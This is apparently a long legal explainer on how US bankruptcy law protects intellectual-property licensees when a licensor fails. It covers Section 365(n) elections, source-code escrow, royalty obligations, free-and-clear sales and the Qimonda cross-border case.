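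An embodiment is a physical or digital form of the intellectual property. The Senate committee's examples were a prototype, the genetic material needed to make a biotechnology product, and source code. The committee required that the parties had agreed before the bankruptcy to give the licensee access to the item, and that the item existed on the day of the filing. The licensee can therefore demand a promised prototype that the licensor had built but not delivered, but the trustee does not have to build one that the licensor had not yet built.

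Brumley suggested limiting embodiments to what the licensee needs to use its license. For a manufacturing process, that might include the technical data required to run the process but not the factory, and for an invention, a sample but not the whole inventory. Kayatta relied on Brumley's letter when Mission argued that Tempnology's goods were embodiments of its patents. He concluded that an embodiment is something limited in number, such as a prototype, and that Congress included embodiments so that licensees could use the underlying rights, which Mission could do without an inventory of towels.

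*Kemeta* shows what delivery can include. The Chapter 7 trustee had refused Invoy's request, and the lender argued that the license wasn't executory because Kemeta had breached it before the bankruptcy. Judge Sontchi thought this absurd, since a debtor could then neither assume nor reject any contract it had already broken. After a two-day hearing, he held that Invoy was entitled to "full delivery, possession and use" of the licensed technology, provided it paid what it owed. Invoy could also inspect, test, copy and photograph every prototype as long as it did not damage them. This is a good result for a licensee, but Invoy had to litigate to get it, even though the Senate committee had expected the trustee's duty to be "essentially ministerial".

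### Before the trustee decides

In the example, six months pass between the developer's filing and its rejection of the license. If the developer's support staff leave in April, the trucking company cannot yet make an election because the developer has not rejected the license. It also cannot safely stop paying and abandon the license, because of the automatic stay.

Paragraph (n)(4) applies until the trustee rejects the contract. If the licensee asks in writing, the trustee must either perform the contract or hand over the intellectual property, to the extent provided in the contract, and must not interfere with the licensee's rights. The trustee chooses whether to perform or hand over the property, and a trustee with no engineers left will prefer to hand it over.

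The paragraph's requirement to "perform" may be narrower than it sounds. The Senate committee wrote that neither (n)(3) nor (n)(4) compels the trustee to perform future affirmative duties, and that the licensee's protection is access to what already exists. If the trucking company's license doesn't entitle it to any source code or documentation, the trustee may have little or nothing to hand over in place of support. The company can still ask the court to set a deadline for assuming or rejecting the license. A licensee that has negotiated a right to receive those materials is in a much stronger position during the months before that decision, when the product may be failing.

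### Escrow

Software companies are often reluctant to give customers their source code because it contains trade secrets. The usual compromise is an escrow, in which the licensor deposits the code with an independent agent, who releases it to the licensee only if a stated event occurs. The agent usually holds source code but can hold any kind of file, including the weights of an AI model.

In writing about supplementary agreements, the Senate committee described a licensor that supplies a finished product and places the secret information needed to make it in escrow with a third party, in case the licensor becomes unable or unwilling to keep supplying it. The licensee keeps its rights under the escrow agreement even if the trustee rejects that agreement along with the license. Cooley's *When Worlds Collide* (2010) also counts escrows for source code and other technology as supplementary agreements.

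To set up an escrow, the trucking company would sign an agreement with the developer and an escrow agent when it signs the license. The developer deposits the source code for version 4, and later the code for version 5. The agent must release the code if the developer goes out of business or leaves a serious defect unrepaired for 30 days. In April, a month after the bankruptcy filing, the software begins sending trucks to a closed depot, and nobody at the developer responds. In May the trucking company asks the agent for the code.

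The trucking company may have trouble getting the code from the escrow agent. Contreras notes that escrow agents are wary of liability and that, if the licensor objects, their contracts usually let them keep the deposit until a court orders its release. A trustee who hopes to sell the software might well object. But Section 365(n) forbids the trustee to interfere with the licensee's right to obtain the intellectual property "from another entity", which includes an escrow agent. This applies before rejection under paragraph (n)(4) and after an election under (n)(3). If the release conditions have been met, the company has a strong argument that the bankruptcy court should order the trustee to withdraw the objection. Once the objection is withdrawn, the company gets the code and its own programmers can correct the route.

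Several drafting steps make this more likely to work. Some come from a practitioner's guide by the lawyer Heather Meeker, which Contreras excerpts, and others follow from the statute and the cases.

1. The license should refer to the escrow agreement and describe it as supplementary to the license. A court will look at what the agreement does, but there is no reason to leave the connection in doubt.
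2. The licensee should be a party to the escrow agreement. In a two-party escrow, only the licensor and the agent sign, and the licensee depends on the licensor to keep it on a list of beneficiaries.
3. The licensor should grant the right to use the source code now, in the words "hereby grants", and the licensee should agree not to use that right until the release. Meeker warns against a promise that the licensor "shall grant" a license later, because courts are reluctant to order a party to grant one. *Storm* adds a second reason, since a promise of a future license may count for nothing after the filing.
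4. The grant should cover copying and modifying the code, at least to maintain it and correct errors. Otherwise the licensee could end up with code that it may read but not repair.
5. Release should not depend on the bankruptcy filing alone, because a trustee could attack such a trigger under Section 365(e)'s limits on bankruptcy clauses. A failure to provide support, or the end of the licensor's business, is safer.
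6. The licensor should deposit new source code whenever it ships a new version, and someone should check that the deposit is complete and can be turned into a working program. Meeker reports that deposits are often out of date. Code written after the filing is probably beyond the licensee's reach even if it is in the agent's hands.
7. The licensee should pay the agent's fees itself. A company close to bankruptcy may stop paying them, and the agent may refuse to release a deposit while fees are overdue.
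8. The licensor should confirm that it has the right to deposit and license any code that belongs to other companies. A distributor usually cannot give its customers rights in its own supplier's source code.

Even a well-drafted escrow gives the licensee only the code. Programmers often document their work badly, and a licensee such as a trucking company may have nobody who can maintain a large program written by others. Meeker observes that escrows have become much rarer, partly for these reasons and partly because a failed vendor's software is now easier to replace. Escrows are most useful to a licensee that has its own engineers and no good alternative to the product.

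## What the licensee must pay and give up

Under Section 365(n)(2), which appears in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365*, a licensee that keeps its rights after rejection must make "all royalty payments due under such contract", even though the licensor has stopped providing part of what the payments were for. The licensee also waives any right of setoff under the contract and any claim under Section 503(b) for its own performance. In return, the trustee must let it use the technology.

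### The full royalty for the full term

The House Judiciary Committee wrote that a licensee can keep its rights only for the whole remaining term. The trucking company therefore can't elect to keep the route-planning software for just one more year while it looks for a replacement. If it renews for another five years, it owes royalties for all five. If the licensee negotiated a right to cancel on notice when it signed, that clause would probably still work, because the statute requires only payments that are "due" under the contract.

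The House committee also expected the licensee to keep its other promises, except those so closely tied to the licensor's abandoned duties that enforcing them would be unfair. The trucking company must still keep the developer's trade secrets confidential. But a promise to install every new version within 30 days would have no purpose once the developer stops supplying new versions.

The Senate Judiciary Committee described the duty to pay as lasting only "so long as" the trustee and any later owner let the licensee exercise its rights. The statute doesn't state this condition, but a trustee who stopped the trucking company from using the software would have a hard time collecting royalties for it.

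### Setoff

Suppose the trucking company pays the developer $600,000 a year. After rejection, the developer stops fixing bugs, so the company hires outside programmers for $200,000 a year. If the developer were solvent, the company could probably deduct that amount and pay it only $400,000. But if the company elects to keep its license under Section 365(n), it must pay the full $600,000 and seek its losses through an unsecured claim. Section 365(g) preserves that claim, although the House committee noted that it may be smaller than that of a licensee that also lost the technology.

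A tenant, by contrast, can deduct such losses from its rent but has no other claim against the estate for them. A tenant that still owes enough rent can therefore recover its whole loss, while the licensee shares in whatever the unsecured creditors receive.

The committees described the waiver of setoff differently. The Senate committee mentioned only damages from the rejection, while the House committee wrote that the licensee could not set off "any monies" it claimed from the debtor. If the developer had overcharged the trucking company by $50,000 before the bankruptcy, the company could deduct the refund under the Senate's description but not the House's. The statute covers "any right of setoff" with respect to the contract, which fits the House's description better.

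A court is unlikely to let a licensee use recoupment instead of setoff to reduce its royalties. Recoupment reduces a debt because of what the other side owes under the same transaction, while setoff nets debts from separate dealings. The statute mentions only setoff, but it refers to setoff with respect to the license itself, and the Senate committee wanted the estate to receive its royalties "free of offset".

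The licensee has a better argument if it made the deduction before the licensor filed. In *Centura*, a British software distributor held back $20,000 from its license fees because the licensor's subsidiary allegedly owed it about $38,000. It paid about $82,000, less than the contract's $100,000 annual minimum. The licensor went bankrupt and terminated the license for underpayment. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California judged the deduction by the terms of the subsidiary's agreement, which allowed it. The distributor would have met the minimum if that agreement bound the licensor and the subsidiary owed at least $18,000. Both points were in dispute, so the court could not yet rule for the distributor.

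### Work done during the bankruptcy

Section 503(b) covers the costs of running the estate after the filing. The estate normally pays these in full before unsecured creditors receive anything, which is why suppliers are willing to deal with a bankrupt company.

A licensee can have such a claim if it does work for the licensor during the case. Suppose the developer had agreed to pay the trucking company to test the software, and the company did $80,000 of testing between the March filing and the September rejection. The company can ask the estate for the full $80,000 if it ends the license, but it waives the claim if it keeps the license. The waiver covers the claim itself, not just its priority, so the company may recover nothing for six months of work. A licensee should therefore ask for payment as it does the work, before the trustee decides whether to reject the license.

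### What counts as a royalty

The licensee must make only "royalty payments", a term the Code doesn't define. The Senate committee's draft had required "all payments with respect to such rights", meaning the rights the licensee kept. On September 20, 1988, Senator Robert Byrd offered the amendment that changed this, on behalf of Senator DeConcini. The Congressional Record's *Protection of Intellectual Property* (1988) prints an instruction to "strike out" the word "royalty", but the draft clause didn't contain that word, so "strike out" is almost certainly a slip for "insert". The bill the House passed two weeks later, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act of 1987* (1988), has "royalty payments".

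The change made the clause shorter but less helpful to licensees. Under the draft, a licensee could point to the words "with respect to the rights retained" and argue that it owed nothing for support it no longer received. The final text omits those words. Congress probably didn't intend to remove that argument, since the amendment was supposed to be technical and the Senate committee had already used "royalty payments" when it explained the draft.

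The House committee told courts to "look to the substance of the transaction and not the label". Its examples were payments based on the use of the technology or on a percentage of sales. It did not mention fixed fees, which were later at issue in the leading case.

### The French-fry machine

Prize Frize owned the technology for a French-fry vending machine. On March 6, 1991, it granted an exclusive license to make, use and sell the machine, and six days later it filed under Chapter 11. The licensee owed a "license fee" of $1.25 million, with $300,000 due within ten days and the rest in monthly installments of $50,000. Under the contract, it also owed "royalty payments" equal to percentages of its franchise fees, marketing revenue and sales.

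Encino Business Management, which took over the license, stopped paying the installments in September 1991, blaming a design defect. The contract suspended the licensee's obligations for 180 days if a defect forced the machines out of service.

Prize Frize asked the bankruptcy court to let it reject the license and to make Encino choose whether to keep its rights. The court ruled that to keep them, Encino had to pay the overdue $350,000 within seven days and the remaining $400,000 at $50,000 a month. Encino appealed, arguing that the contract distinguished license fees from royalties and that the statute required it to pay only royalties.

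In *Encino Business Management, Inc. v. Prize Frize, Inc.* (1993), an appellate panel of bankruptcy judges ruled against Encino. Judge Perris acknowledged that "royalty" usually means a periodic payment that varies with use, but found that legal authorities also use the word for any payment for intangible property. She adopted the broader meaning because of the House committee's instruction. Otherwise, she wrote, a licensee could avoid paying for its use of the estate's property by calling the payment a license fee or making it a flat sum.

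The Ninth Circuit affirmed. Judge Noonan, in *In Re Prize Frize, Inc.* (1994), wrote that Encino's argument was "not frivolous" but that the parties' choice of names could not alter "the underlying reality". He noted that the Supreme Court's patent cases also use "royalties" for both lump sums and percentages of sales. This reading is sensible because $50,000 a month and 5 percent of sales are two ways of paying for the same license, and Congress had no reason to require one kind of payment and not the other.

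The alleged defect did not help Encino, which had submitted no evidence of it. Encino's contract is still a possible model for how licensees can protect themselves. If a contract suspends or reduces the royalty when the technology fails, the full amount arguably never becomes "due", so paying less is not a setoff. The trucking company's license could provide that the annual fee falls from $600,000 to $400,000 whenever the developer stops fixing bugs. A trustee would call this a disguised setoff, and it is uncertain whether a court would agree. The reduction should at least depend on the missing service and not on the bankruptcy, because Section 365(e) limits clauses triggered by bankruptcy.

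### One price for technology and support

Encino also argued, too late, that part of the $1.25 million was not a royalty because it must have paid for promises that rejection had ended. Prize Frize had promised to defend infringement suits, to sue infringers at its own expense and to cover certain claims against the licensee. It had also stated that the machine's design was free of material defects.

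Noonan agreed that this raised a real question but refused to decide it because Encino had not presented it to the lower courts. Perris had written that Encino was "arguably correct" that a fee is not a royalty to the extent that it pays for the licensor's continuing duties. But Encino's contract stated that the license fee was for the grant of the license, so she treated all of it as a royalty.

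The two opinions leave a licensee that pays a single fee in a weak position. It can ask the court to divide the fee, but no appeals court has told judges to do so, and the licensee would need evidence of what the support was worth. Meanwhile, it must decide how much to pay, and if it pays too little, the trustee may argue that the licensee has lost its rights.

The parties can avoid this problem by pricing the technology and the services separately in the contract. If the trucking company's license charges $400,000 a year for the software and $200,000 for bug fixes and training, the company can keep the software for $400,000 and spend the other $200,000 on its own programmers. Its unsecured claim then matters much less, because it is no longer paying for services it doesn't receive.

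The prices must be realistic, because a court can look past the name "support fee" just as it can look past "license fee". If the contract charged $50,000 for the software and $550,000 for occasional telephone support, a trustee could argue that most of the support fee was really a royalty. An invoice history, or a price list that the developer uses with other customers, would help the trucking company show that the division was genuine.

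### Who receives the royalties

A bankrupt licensor often sells its technology, and the licensor and the buyer may then both claim the licensee's royalties. This happened in the bankruptcy of CellNet, which was developing a wireless network for reading utility meters.

In 1997 CellNet formed a joint venture, BCN, with Bechtel Enterprises. BCN received an exclusive license to CellNet's technology outside the United States and paid a royalty of 3 percent of its gross revenues. CellNet filed for bankruptcy in February 2000 and agreed to sell nearly all its assets to Schlumberger. The sale agreement let Schlumberger exclude anything connected with the joint venture, and on March 24 Schlumberger excluded the BCN licenses. CellNet then rejected the licenses, and BCN elected to keep its rights. Bechtel bought out the joint venture and agreed to pay $2.25 million to cover all of BCN's future royalties.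 The money went into escrow because both CellNet and Schlumberger claimed it.

Schlumberger excluded the contracts even though they produced income. In *Schlumberger Resource Management Services, Inc. v. CellNet Data Systems, Inc.* (2002), Judge McKelvie noted that the record did not explain why, but that the licenses also required the licensor to update the technology and provide consulting and support. Schlumberger seems to have hoped that rejection would end those duties and that it would still receive the royalties as the technology's new owner.

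McKelvie awarded the royalties to CellNet, and the Third Circuit agreed. Both courts relied on the words "due under such contract". McKelvie read them as fixing both the amount of the royalties and who receives them. The contract named CellNet, and Schlumberger had refused to buy the contract.

Schlumberger's best argument was an analogy to real estate leases. If someone buys a shopping center whose former owner rejected a tenant's lease, and the tenant stays, the tenant pays rent to the new owner. Congress had modeled Section 365(n) on the rule for tenants. In *In re CellNet Data Systems* (2003), Judge Nygaard called the analogy "powerful" but rejected it because the landlord's right to rent depends on state property law that has no equivalent for intellectual property. He did not explain the difference in much detail. His stronger reason was that Schlumberger itself had written the exclusion,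 which covered "all proceeds" of the excluded contracts. Schlumberger ended up with technology it could not use outside the United States and no royalties to compensate, but it could have avoided this by buying the licenses or bargaining for the royalties alone.

The result might be different if the sale agreement did not mention the license. Nygaard accepted that a right to royalties originally comes from owning the technology, and he discussed older patent cases in which future royalties pass to the buyer unless the seller expressly keeps them. A licensee that receives two invoices can ask the bankruptcy court who is entitled to the money, or pay into escrow, as Bechtel did.

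The royalties a licensee pays after its election may go to the licensor's lender, or to whoever buys the license agreement from that lender in a foreclosure. *A Secured Creditors Rights to Intellectual Property Licensed by a Debtor*, an American Bankruptcy Institute article, explains that lenders to technology companies often take the companies' license agreements and the income from them as collateral. The royalties remain due after the bankruptcy case has closed and the licensor no longer exists.

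### Comparing the choices

Suppose a manufacturer of dialysis machines licenses a patented pump for $2 million a year, including engineering support, and the license has five years left. The licensor goes bankrupt and rejects the license. Replacing the support will cost the manufacturer $3 million over the five years. Unsecured creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar. If the manufacturer also gave up the pump, a substitute with equivalent support would cost $15 million.

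If the manufacturer ends the license, it spends $15 million instead of the $10 million it had agreed to pay. It has a claim for the $5 million difference, on which it receives $500,000. If it keeps the license under Section 365(n), it pays $10 million in royalties and $3 million for support, and receives $300,000 on its claim.

Now suppose the license is for a trademark. The licensor had promised advertising that will cost the licensee $3 million to replace, and state law allows the licensee to deduct that loss from its royalties. The licensee therefore pays the licensor $7 million and spends $3 million on advertising.

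| | End the patent license | Keep the patent license | Keep the trademark license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to the licensor | $0 | $10 million | $7 million |
| Paid for replacements | $15 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Received on the unsecured claim | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | $0 |
| Net cost over five years | $14.5 million | $12.7 million | $10 million |

The trademark licensee pays what it would have paid if the licensor had kept its promises. The patent licensee pays $2.7 million more, which goes to the licensor's creditors. It should still keep its license here, because ending it would cost another $1.8 million. Ending the license would be better only if the patent licensee could replace both the pump and the support for less than $13 million.

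Justice Sotomayor pointed out this difference in her concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2019 trademark case, calling trademark licensees' rights after rejection "more expansive in some respects" than those of other licensees. Whether a trademark licensee can make the deduction still depends on its contract and state law, and the law firm Baker McKenzie regards the treatment of payments under rejected trademark licenses as an open question. If the deduction fails, the trademark licensee's net cost is also $12.7 million.

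### Is the bargain fair?

Noonan thought that Section 365(n) struck "a fair balance" because the licensor cannot take back the rights it sold and the licensee must pay to use them. That argument is persuasive when the royalty pays only for technology, but less so for the dialysis manufacturer, which pays the full price of a pump with support and receives only the pump. The estate collects $10 million without spending anything on engineers, so it does better than a solvent licensor that provided the promised support.

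The argument for the rule is that other creditors also have losses. If the manufacturer could deduct its $3 million loss from its royalties, it would recover the full amount, while a supplier that the bankrupt company never paid would receive 10 cents on the dollar. The Senate committee was also concerned that a licensor might need its royalties to reorganize, and a few large deductions could leave it with almost no income.

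But bankruptcy law doesn't usually require equality here. It lets tenants deduct their losses from the rent, even though a landlord may need the rent just as badly. The royalties may also go to a secured lender, in which case the unpaid supplier gains nothing from the manufacturer's sacrifice.

Licensees have also received less in return for the waiver since 2019, because they no longer need it for protection from *Lubrizol* and gain only the benefits that Section 365(n) adds to the general rule. Those benefits may still justify the waiver for a licensee that needs the source code to survive, but they add very little for one that already has everything it needs.

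### Prepaid and royalty-free licenses

If a fully paid license counts as executory, the licensee loses nothing by waiving setoff, because it has no royalties left to deduct from.

Unpaid installments of a fixed license fee can be royalties. Encino's fee was fixed at $1.25 million from the beginning, but the installments it hadn't yet paid were still royalties. A trustee can also argue that a charge is really a royalty even if the license is labeled "royalty-free". For example, a software company might grant a "royalty-free" license but charge $1 million a year for "platform access", while providing little besides permission to use the program.

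Paying in advance also makes ending the license expensive. If the dialysis manufacturer had paid its $10 million on the first day of the five years, keeping the license would cost the same $12.7 million in total. Ending it would bring the total to $23.5 million, because the manufacturer would spend another $15 million on a substitute and recover only $1.5 million through its claim. A trademark licensee that pays in advance loses the chance to deduct damages, so its net cost rises from $10 million to $12.7 million. A licensor that needs cash may offer a discount for early payment, but it is also the kind of licensor most likely to go bankrupt.

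## How a sale or a foreign bankruptcy can threaten the license

Section 365(n) protects a licensee when the trustee rejects the license. But the trustee may instead sell the technology, and Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code allows a sale "free and clear of any interest" that someone else has in the property. If a license counts as such an interest, the buyer may take the technology free of the license, even if the trustee never rejects the license.

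### Five conditions

Free-and-clear sales exist mostly to deal with liens. A factory with a mortgage is easier to sell if the buyer gets clean title and the lender is paid from the price. To remove any interest, the trustee must meet at least one of five conditions:

1. Law outside bankruptcy permits a sale free of the interest.
2. The holder of the interest consents.
3. The interest is a lien, and the price is greater than the total value of all liens on the property.
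4. The interest is in genuine dispute.
5. A court could make the holder accept money in place of the interest.

The first condition usually favors the licensee, since someone who buys a patent outside bankruptcy takes it subject to existing licenses. The third is irrelevant because a license is not a lien. The fourth requires a real dispute, for example over whether the licensor validly granted the license.

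The fifth condition is harder to predict. A licensee can argue that a court would order the licensor to stop interfering with its sales rather than make the licensee accept money. The trustee can answer that courts sometimes award damages when they could have ordered an injunction. Courts are still working out what the condition means, and *Ch. 11 Free-And-Clear Sale Ruling Takes Pragmatic Approach* (Wender and Alifarag, 2025) discusses a New York bankruptcy court's ruling on it from March 2025.

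Consent is the condition most likely to take a licensee by surprise, because a court can treat silence as consent. The Seventh Circuit held in 2002 that a party consents to a sale if it receives notice and does not object.

### Adequate protection

Under Section 363(e), the court must block the sale or attach conditions that provide "adequate protection" to anyone with an interest in the property, but only if the holder of the interest asks for it. The protection is usually payment out of the sale price for the value of the lost interest, which is much better than an unsecured claim.

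Suppose the trucking company's software developer is in bankruptcy, and a rival carrier offers $8 million for the software if the trucking company's license ends, or $5 million if it continues. The license is worth $4 million to the trucking company. If the court orders the trustee to pay the company that amount for ending the license, the estate keeps $4 million, so the trustee should sell the software with the license in place for $5 million. If the license were worth $1 million, the estate would keep $7 million, and ending the license would make sense. If the trucking company never asks for protection, it could lose a $4 million license and have at most an unsecured claim, worth $400,000 if unsecured creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar.

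This works less well when the buyer is a lender making a credit bid, because the sale may produce no cash from which to pay the licensee. A licensee facing a credit bid should ask the court to let it keep its license or to make the lender pay cash for it.

### A warehouse at a steel mill

The leading case on whether a sale can defeat rights that Section 365 protects involved a tenant. In February 1999 Qualitech, which owned a steel mill in Indiana, leased land at the mill to Precision Industries for ten years at $1 a year. Precision built and stocked a warehouse there to supply the mill. Qualitech filed under Chapter 11 less than a month after signing the lease, and its senior lenders bought the mill with a credit bid of $180 million. The sale order transferred the property free and clear of all interests except those it listed, and it did not list Precision's lease.

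Precision had notice of the sale hearing but did not object. It kept negotiating with the new owner, which still had time to take over the lease. The talks failed, Precision padlocked the empty warehouse, and the new owner hired a locksmith to change the locks. Precision sued, claiming that Section 365(h) gave it the right to stay.

District Judge David Hamilton agreed with Precision. He thought that the specific provision on tenants should prevail over the general one on sales, and that a landlord could not evict a tenant by "selling the property out from under the lessee". The Seventh Circuit reversed him in *Precision Industries, Inc. v. Qualitech Steel SBQ, LLC* (Rovner, 2003).

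Judge Rovner gave three reasons. Neither provision refers to the other, although Congress used cross-references elsewhere in both sections. Section 365(h) applies when a trustee "rejects" a lease, and Qualitech had sold the land instead. Section 363(e) already protects tenants, who can ask for compensation. She did not decide whether Qualitech had met any of the five conditions, because Precision did not dispute the point.

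### A restaurant at a ski resort

The Ninth Circuit followed *Qualitech* in *In the Matter of Spanish Peaks Holdings II, LLC* (Block, 2017), a case lawyers often call *Pinnacle* after one of the tenants. Pinnacle had a 99-year lease on restaurant space at a Montana resort for $1,000 a year, when the market rent was at least $40,000. The same man had signed the original lease for both landlord and tenant. A second company he owned had a 60-year lease on another part of the resort. The resort's main creditor, which was owed more than $122 million, bought the resort at auction for $26.1 million.

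Unlike Precision, these tenants objected before the sale. But they argued only that they could stay, and did not ask for adequate protection until after the sale. They also gave the bankruptcy court no evidence that losing the leases would cost them anything. Pinnacle had not run a restaurant there since 2011.

Judge Block agreed with Rovner that a sale is not a rejection, even if it has much the same effect on the tenant. He called adequate protection a "powerful check" on abuse and noted that it need not be money. A New York district court had held in 2014, in *Dishi & Sons v. Bay Condos*, that adequate protection could mean letting the tenant stay.

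Block also held that the sale met the first condition because nonbankruptcy law permitted a sale free of the leases. Under Montana law, a lender that forecloses on a mortgage can end any lease signed after the mortgage. The resort's lender could have foreclosed, and Block considered that enough, even though no foreclosure took place. The court in *Dishi* had read the condition more narrowly, to cover only sales that the owner itself could make free of the interest.

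Block's reading could hurt licensees, because technology companies often borrow against their intellectual property. If a lender's lien is older than a license and foreclosure would end that license, a trustee could argue that the first condition is met. Under state commercial law, a nonexclusive licensee that got its license in the ordinary course of the licensor's business generally takes its rights free of the lien. An exclusive licensee should ask the lender, when the license is signed, to agree to respect it after a foreclosure, an agreement the Montana tenants did not have.

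### Two rulings on licenses

Unlike the two appeals court cases, *The Compak Companies Inc v. Johnson et al* (Grady, 2009), in a federal district court in Illinois, involved intellectual property, specifically patents on a container for communion wine and wafers. A buyer had acquired the bankrupt owner's assets in a free-and-clear sale. The company that later took over those assets sued, claiming that the owner had wrongly licensed the patents to a company called DuoTech.

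Grady read *Qualitech* to mean that Section 365(n) does not stop a trustee from ending a license through a sale, provided the sale meets one of the five conditions. But DuoTech kept its license because it had not received proper notice of the sale, as Chicago IP Litigation's *Lack of Notice Voids Bankruptcy Sale as to Patent Licenses* (2009) explains. Grady's statement about Section 365(n) is still a warning to licensees, though the result did not depend on it.

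In *Crumbs*, the cupcake case, Judge Kaplan held that a sale does not end a licensee's rights under Section 365(n) unless the licensee consents. The buyer argued that the six licensees had consented by not objecting. Kaplan thought they had no reason to object, because the papers barely mentioned them. The only reference to ending third-party licenses was ten words in a 29-page proposed order, part of a 129-page filing. The sale agreement relied on a schedule that listed the licenses among the contracts the buyer was not taking, but the debtors had not attached it. Kaplan suspected a deliberate attempt to hide what the sale would do.

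The debtors' conduct also hurt the buyer's case. The day after the court approved the sale, they asked to reject the same licenses, which would have been pointless if the sale had already ended them. They later withdrew that request.

Kaplan followed the bankruptcy courts that had put tenants' rights above Section 363(f). He reasoned that Congress had given licensees specific rights, and that those rights would mean little if a trustee could avoid them by selling the property. He rejected *Qualitech*, although he didn't answer Rovner's arguments one by one.

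Weil's *Crumbs Bake Shop Finds Layers of Rights Under a Rejected Trademark License* describes this part of the ruling as unclear but suggests that it depends on Kaplan's view that Section 365(n) covers trademarks. If so, this part of the ruling is little help to trademark licensees today, because most courts would not apply Section 365(n) to trademarks. Those licensees can rely on the Supreme Court's 2019 rule about rejection, but they have no specific provision to invoke against a sale under Section 363(f).

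### Which side is right

The strongest argument for *Qualitech* is the statute's text. Section 363(f) covers "any interest", and Congress could have written an exception for tenants or licensees. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision does not create one. It held that rejection gives the estate no more than the debtor had, but Congress designed Section 363(f) to let an estate do some things a solvent owner could not.

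Rovner's second reason, however, is weaker for licenses than for leases. Section 365(h) protects tenants only once the trustee rejects the lease, but the trustee's duty under paragraph (n)(4) not to interfere with a licensee's rights applies before rejection, and a sale that ends those rights looks like interference. This argument may be better than the one Kaplan made, and it would let a court accept *Qualitech* for tenants and still protect licensees.

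A trustee would answer that this duty gives no protection from the avoiding powers, so it might not stop a sale either. But the Senate Judiciary Committee did not mention sales when it described that limit. It also expected the trustee's "successors in interest" to let a licensee use the technology in return for royalties, which suggests it thought the license would survive a change of owner.

The five conditions may matter more than the choice between these readings. Precision never contested whether they were met, and the Montana tenants' leases were junior to a mortgage. If a patent licensee has priority over any lender, refuses consent and holds an undisputed license, the trustee can rely on little except the fifth condition. Even a court that follows *Qualitech* could then refuse to let the sale end the license.

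A sale of the licensor's assets may still threaten the licensee's rights under Section 365(n). Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* states that a sale cannot strip a licensee of these rights, which "generally survive", but it cites no case, and the law is less settled than that. Law Journal Newsletters' *Sunbeam Eclipsed* (2013) was more accurate when it warned, after a ruling by a Virginia bankruptcy court, that a free-and-clear sale might override them. No federal appeals court has decided the question for Section 365(n), and Christensen (2024) still found courts divided on the related question for leases.

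A more recent ruling by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, *In re Village Roadshow Entertainment Group USA Inc*, also leaves the question open. A film company that had filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 sold its derivative rights over the objections of Warner Brothers and Regency, which were parties to agreements about those rights. But the company was assuming the rights and assigning them to the buyer, not selling property to cut off a licensee's rights.

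### What to do before the sale

A licensee should ask the court for notice of all filings as soon as its licensor goes bankrupt, because sales can move quickly. Crumbs filed its sale motion three days after its bankruptcy petition, and the court approved the sale within seven weeks. The licensee needs to read the proposed order and the sale agreement, including the schedules, and ask for any missing schedules.

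The licensee should then send the trustee a written request under paragraph (n)(4) and file an objection before the deadline. The objection should state that the licensee does not consent and that the trustee has not met any of the other conditions. The licensee should use the same filing to ask for adequate protection, preferably continued use of the technology, with payment from the sale price as a fallback. It should bring evidence of the license's value, such as the cost of a substitute or the sales that depend on it.

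The licensee can also ask the court to make the trustee assume or reject the license before the sale. If the trustee rejects it, Section 365(n) plainly applies. Block expressly left open what happens when a trustee formally rejects a lease and then tries to sell the property free of it.

The wording of the sale order is the licensee's best protection. The order should name the license and state that the buyer takes the technology subject to it, including the licensee's rights under Section 365(n). A vague exception is risky. The Montana order excepted "any right a lessee may have" under Section 365(h) but left those rights to be decided later, and the court then ruled against the tenants. The order should also specify who will receive the royalties, since the buyer may not be entitled to them.

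If the court approves a sale that ends the license, the licensee normally has 14 days to appeal and should ask for a stay. Without a stay, Section 363(m) protects the validity of a sale to a good-faith buyer even if the licensee wins the appeal. Block allowed the Montana tenants' appeal to go ahead because they wanted only to keep their leases, not to undo the sale, but relying on that distinction is risky.

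### Qimonda's ten thousand patents

A licensor may also go bankrupt in a country with no equivalent of Section 365(n). Qimonda, a German maker of memory chips, filed for insolvency in Munich in January 2009. Its main assets were about 10,000 patents, some 4,000 of them American.

Chip makers had overlapping rights under about 420,000 patents, and it was practically impossible to design a new chip without infringing at least one. They dealt with this through cross-licenses, in which each company lets the other use its patents, sometimes with a balancing payment. Qimonda had such agreements with Samsung, IBM, Intel, Micron and others. Once Qimonda stopped making chips, its permission to use other companies' patents was worth nothing to its creditors.

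The Munich court appointed Michael Jaffé as administrator, a position like that of a US trustee. He wrote to the licensees that their licenses, including those under the US patents, were no longer enforceable. He relied on Section 103 of the German Insolvency Code, which lets an administrator decide whether to keep performing a contract and has no special rule for intellectual property. He planned to license the patents again, this time for cash.

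Jaffé needed help from a US court to control the American patents. Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted in 2005 and based on a United Nations model law, lets the representative in a foreign insolvency case ask for that help. The bankruptcy court in Virginia put him in charge of Qimonda's US assets, but its order also made Section 365 apply. Samsung and another chip maker, Elpida, then elected to keep their licenses. Jaffé asked the bankruptcy judge, Stephen Mitchell, to remove Section 365 from the order, and Mitchell agreed. On appeal, a district court told him to reconsider.

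### Weighing creditors against chip makers

Under Section 1522(a), a court can give a foreign representative this kind of discretionary help only if the interests of creditors and other interested parties, including the debtor, are "sufficiently protected". Mitchell held a four-day hearing in 2011 to find out what each side stood to lose.

Jaffé's economist estimated that relicensing the US memory-chip patents would bring in about $47 million a year, a small fraction of what the licensees spent on research. Jaffé also promised to charge reasonable and nondiscriminatory royalties and to arbitrate disputes over the rate.

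The licensees answered that they had built factories in reliance on the cross-licenses, and that a new factory could cost more than $5 billion. Once a company has built its factory, it can no longer design around a patent whose owner wants too much for it, so even a fair royalty leaves it worse off than if it had known from the beginning that it would have to pay. Even new licenses could end in the same way as the old ones if Jaffé sold the patents to a company that then filed for insolvency in Germany.

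The licensees could not say which of Qimonda's patents their chips used. Mitchell accepted their explanation that a cross-license is meant to make checking unnecessary. He found the balance close but decided for the licensees. The estate could still license the US patents to companies that did not already have licenses and earn whatever German law allowed from the rest of the portfolio, and honoring the old licenses required no work from Jaffé.

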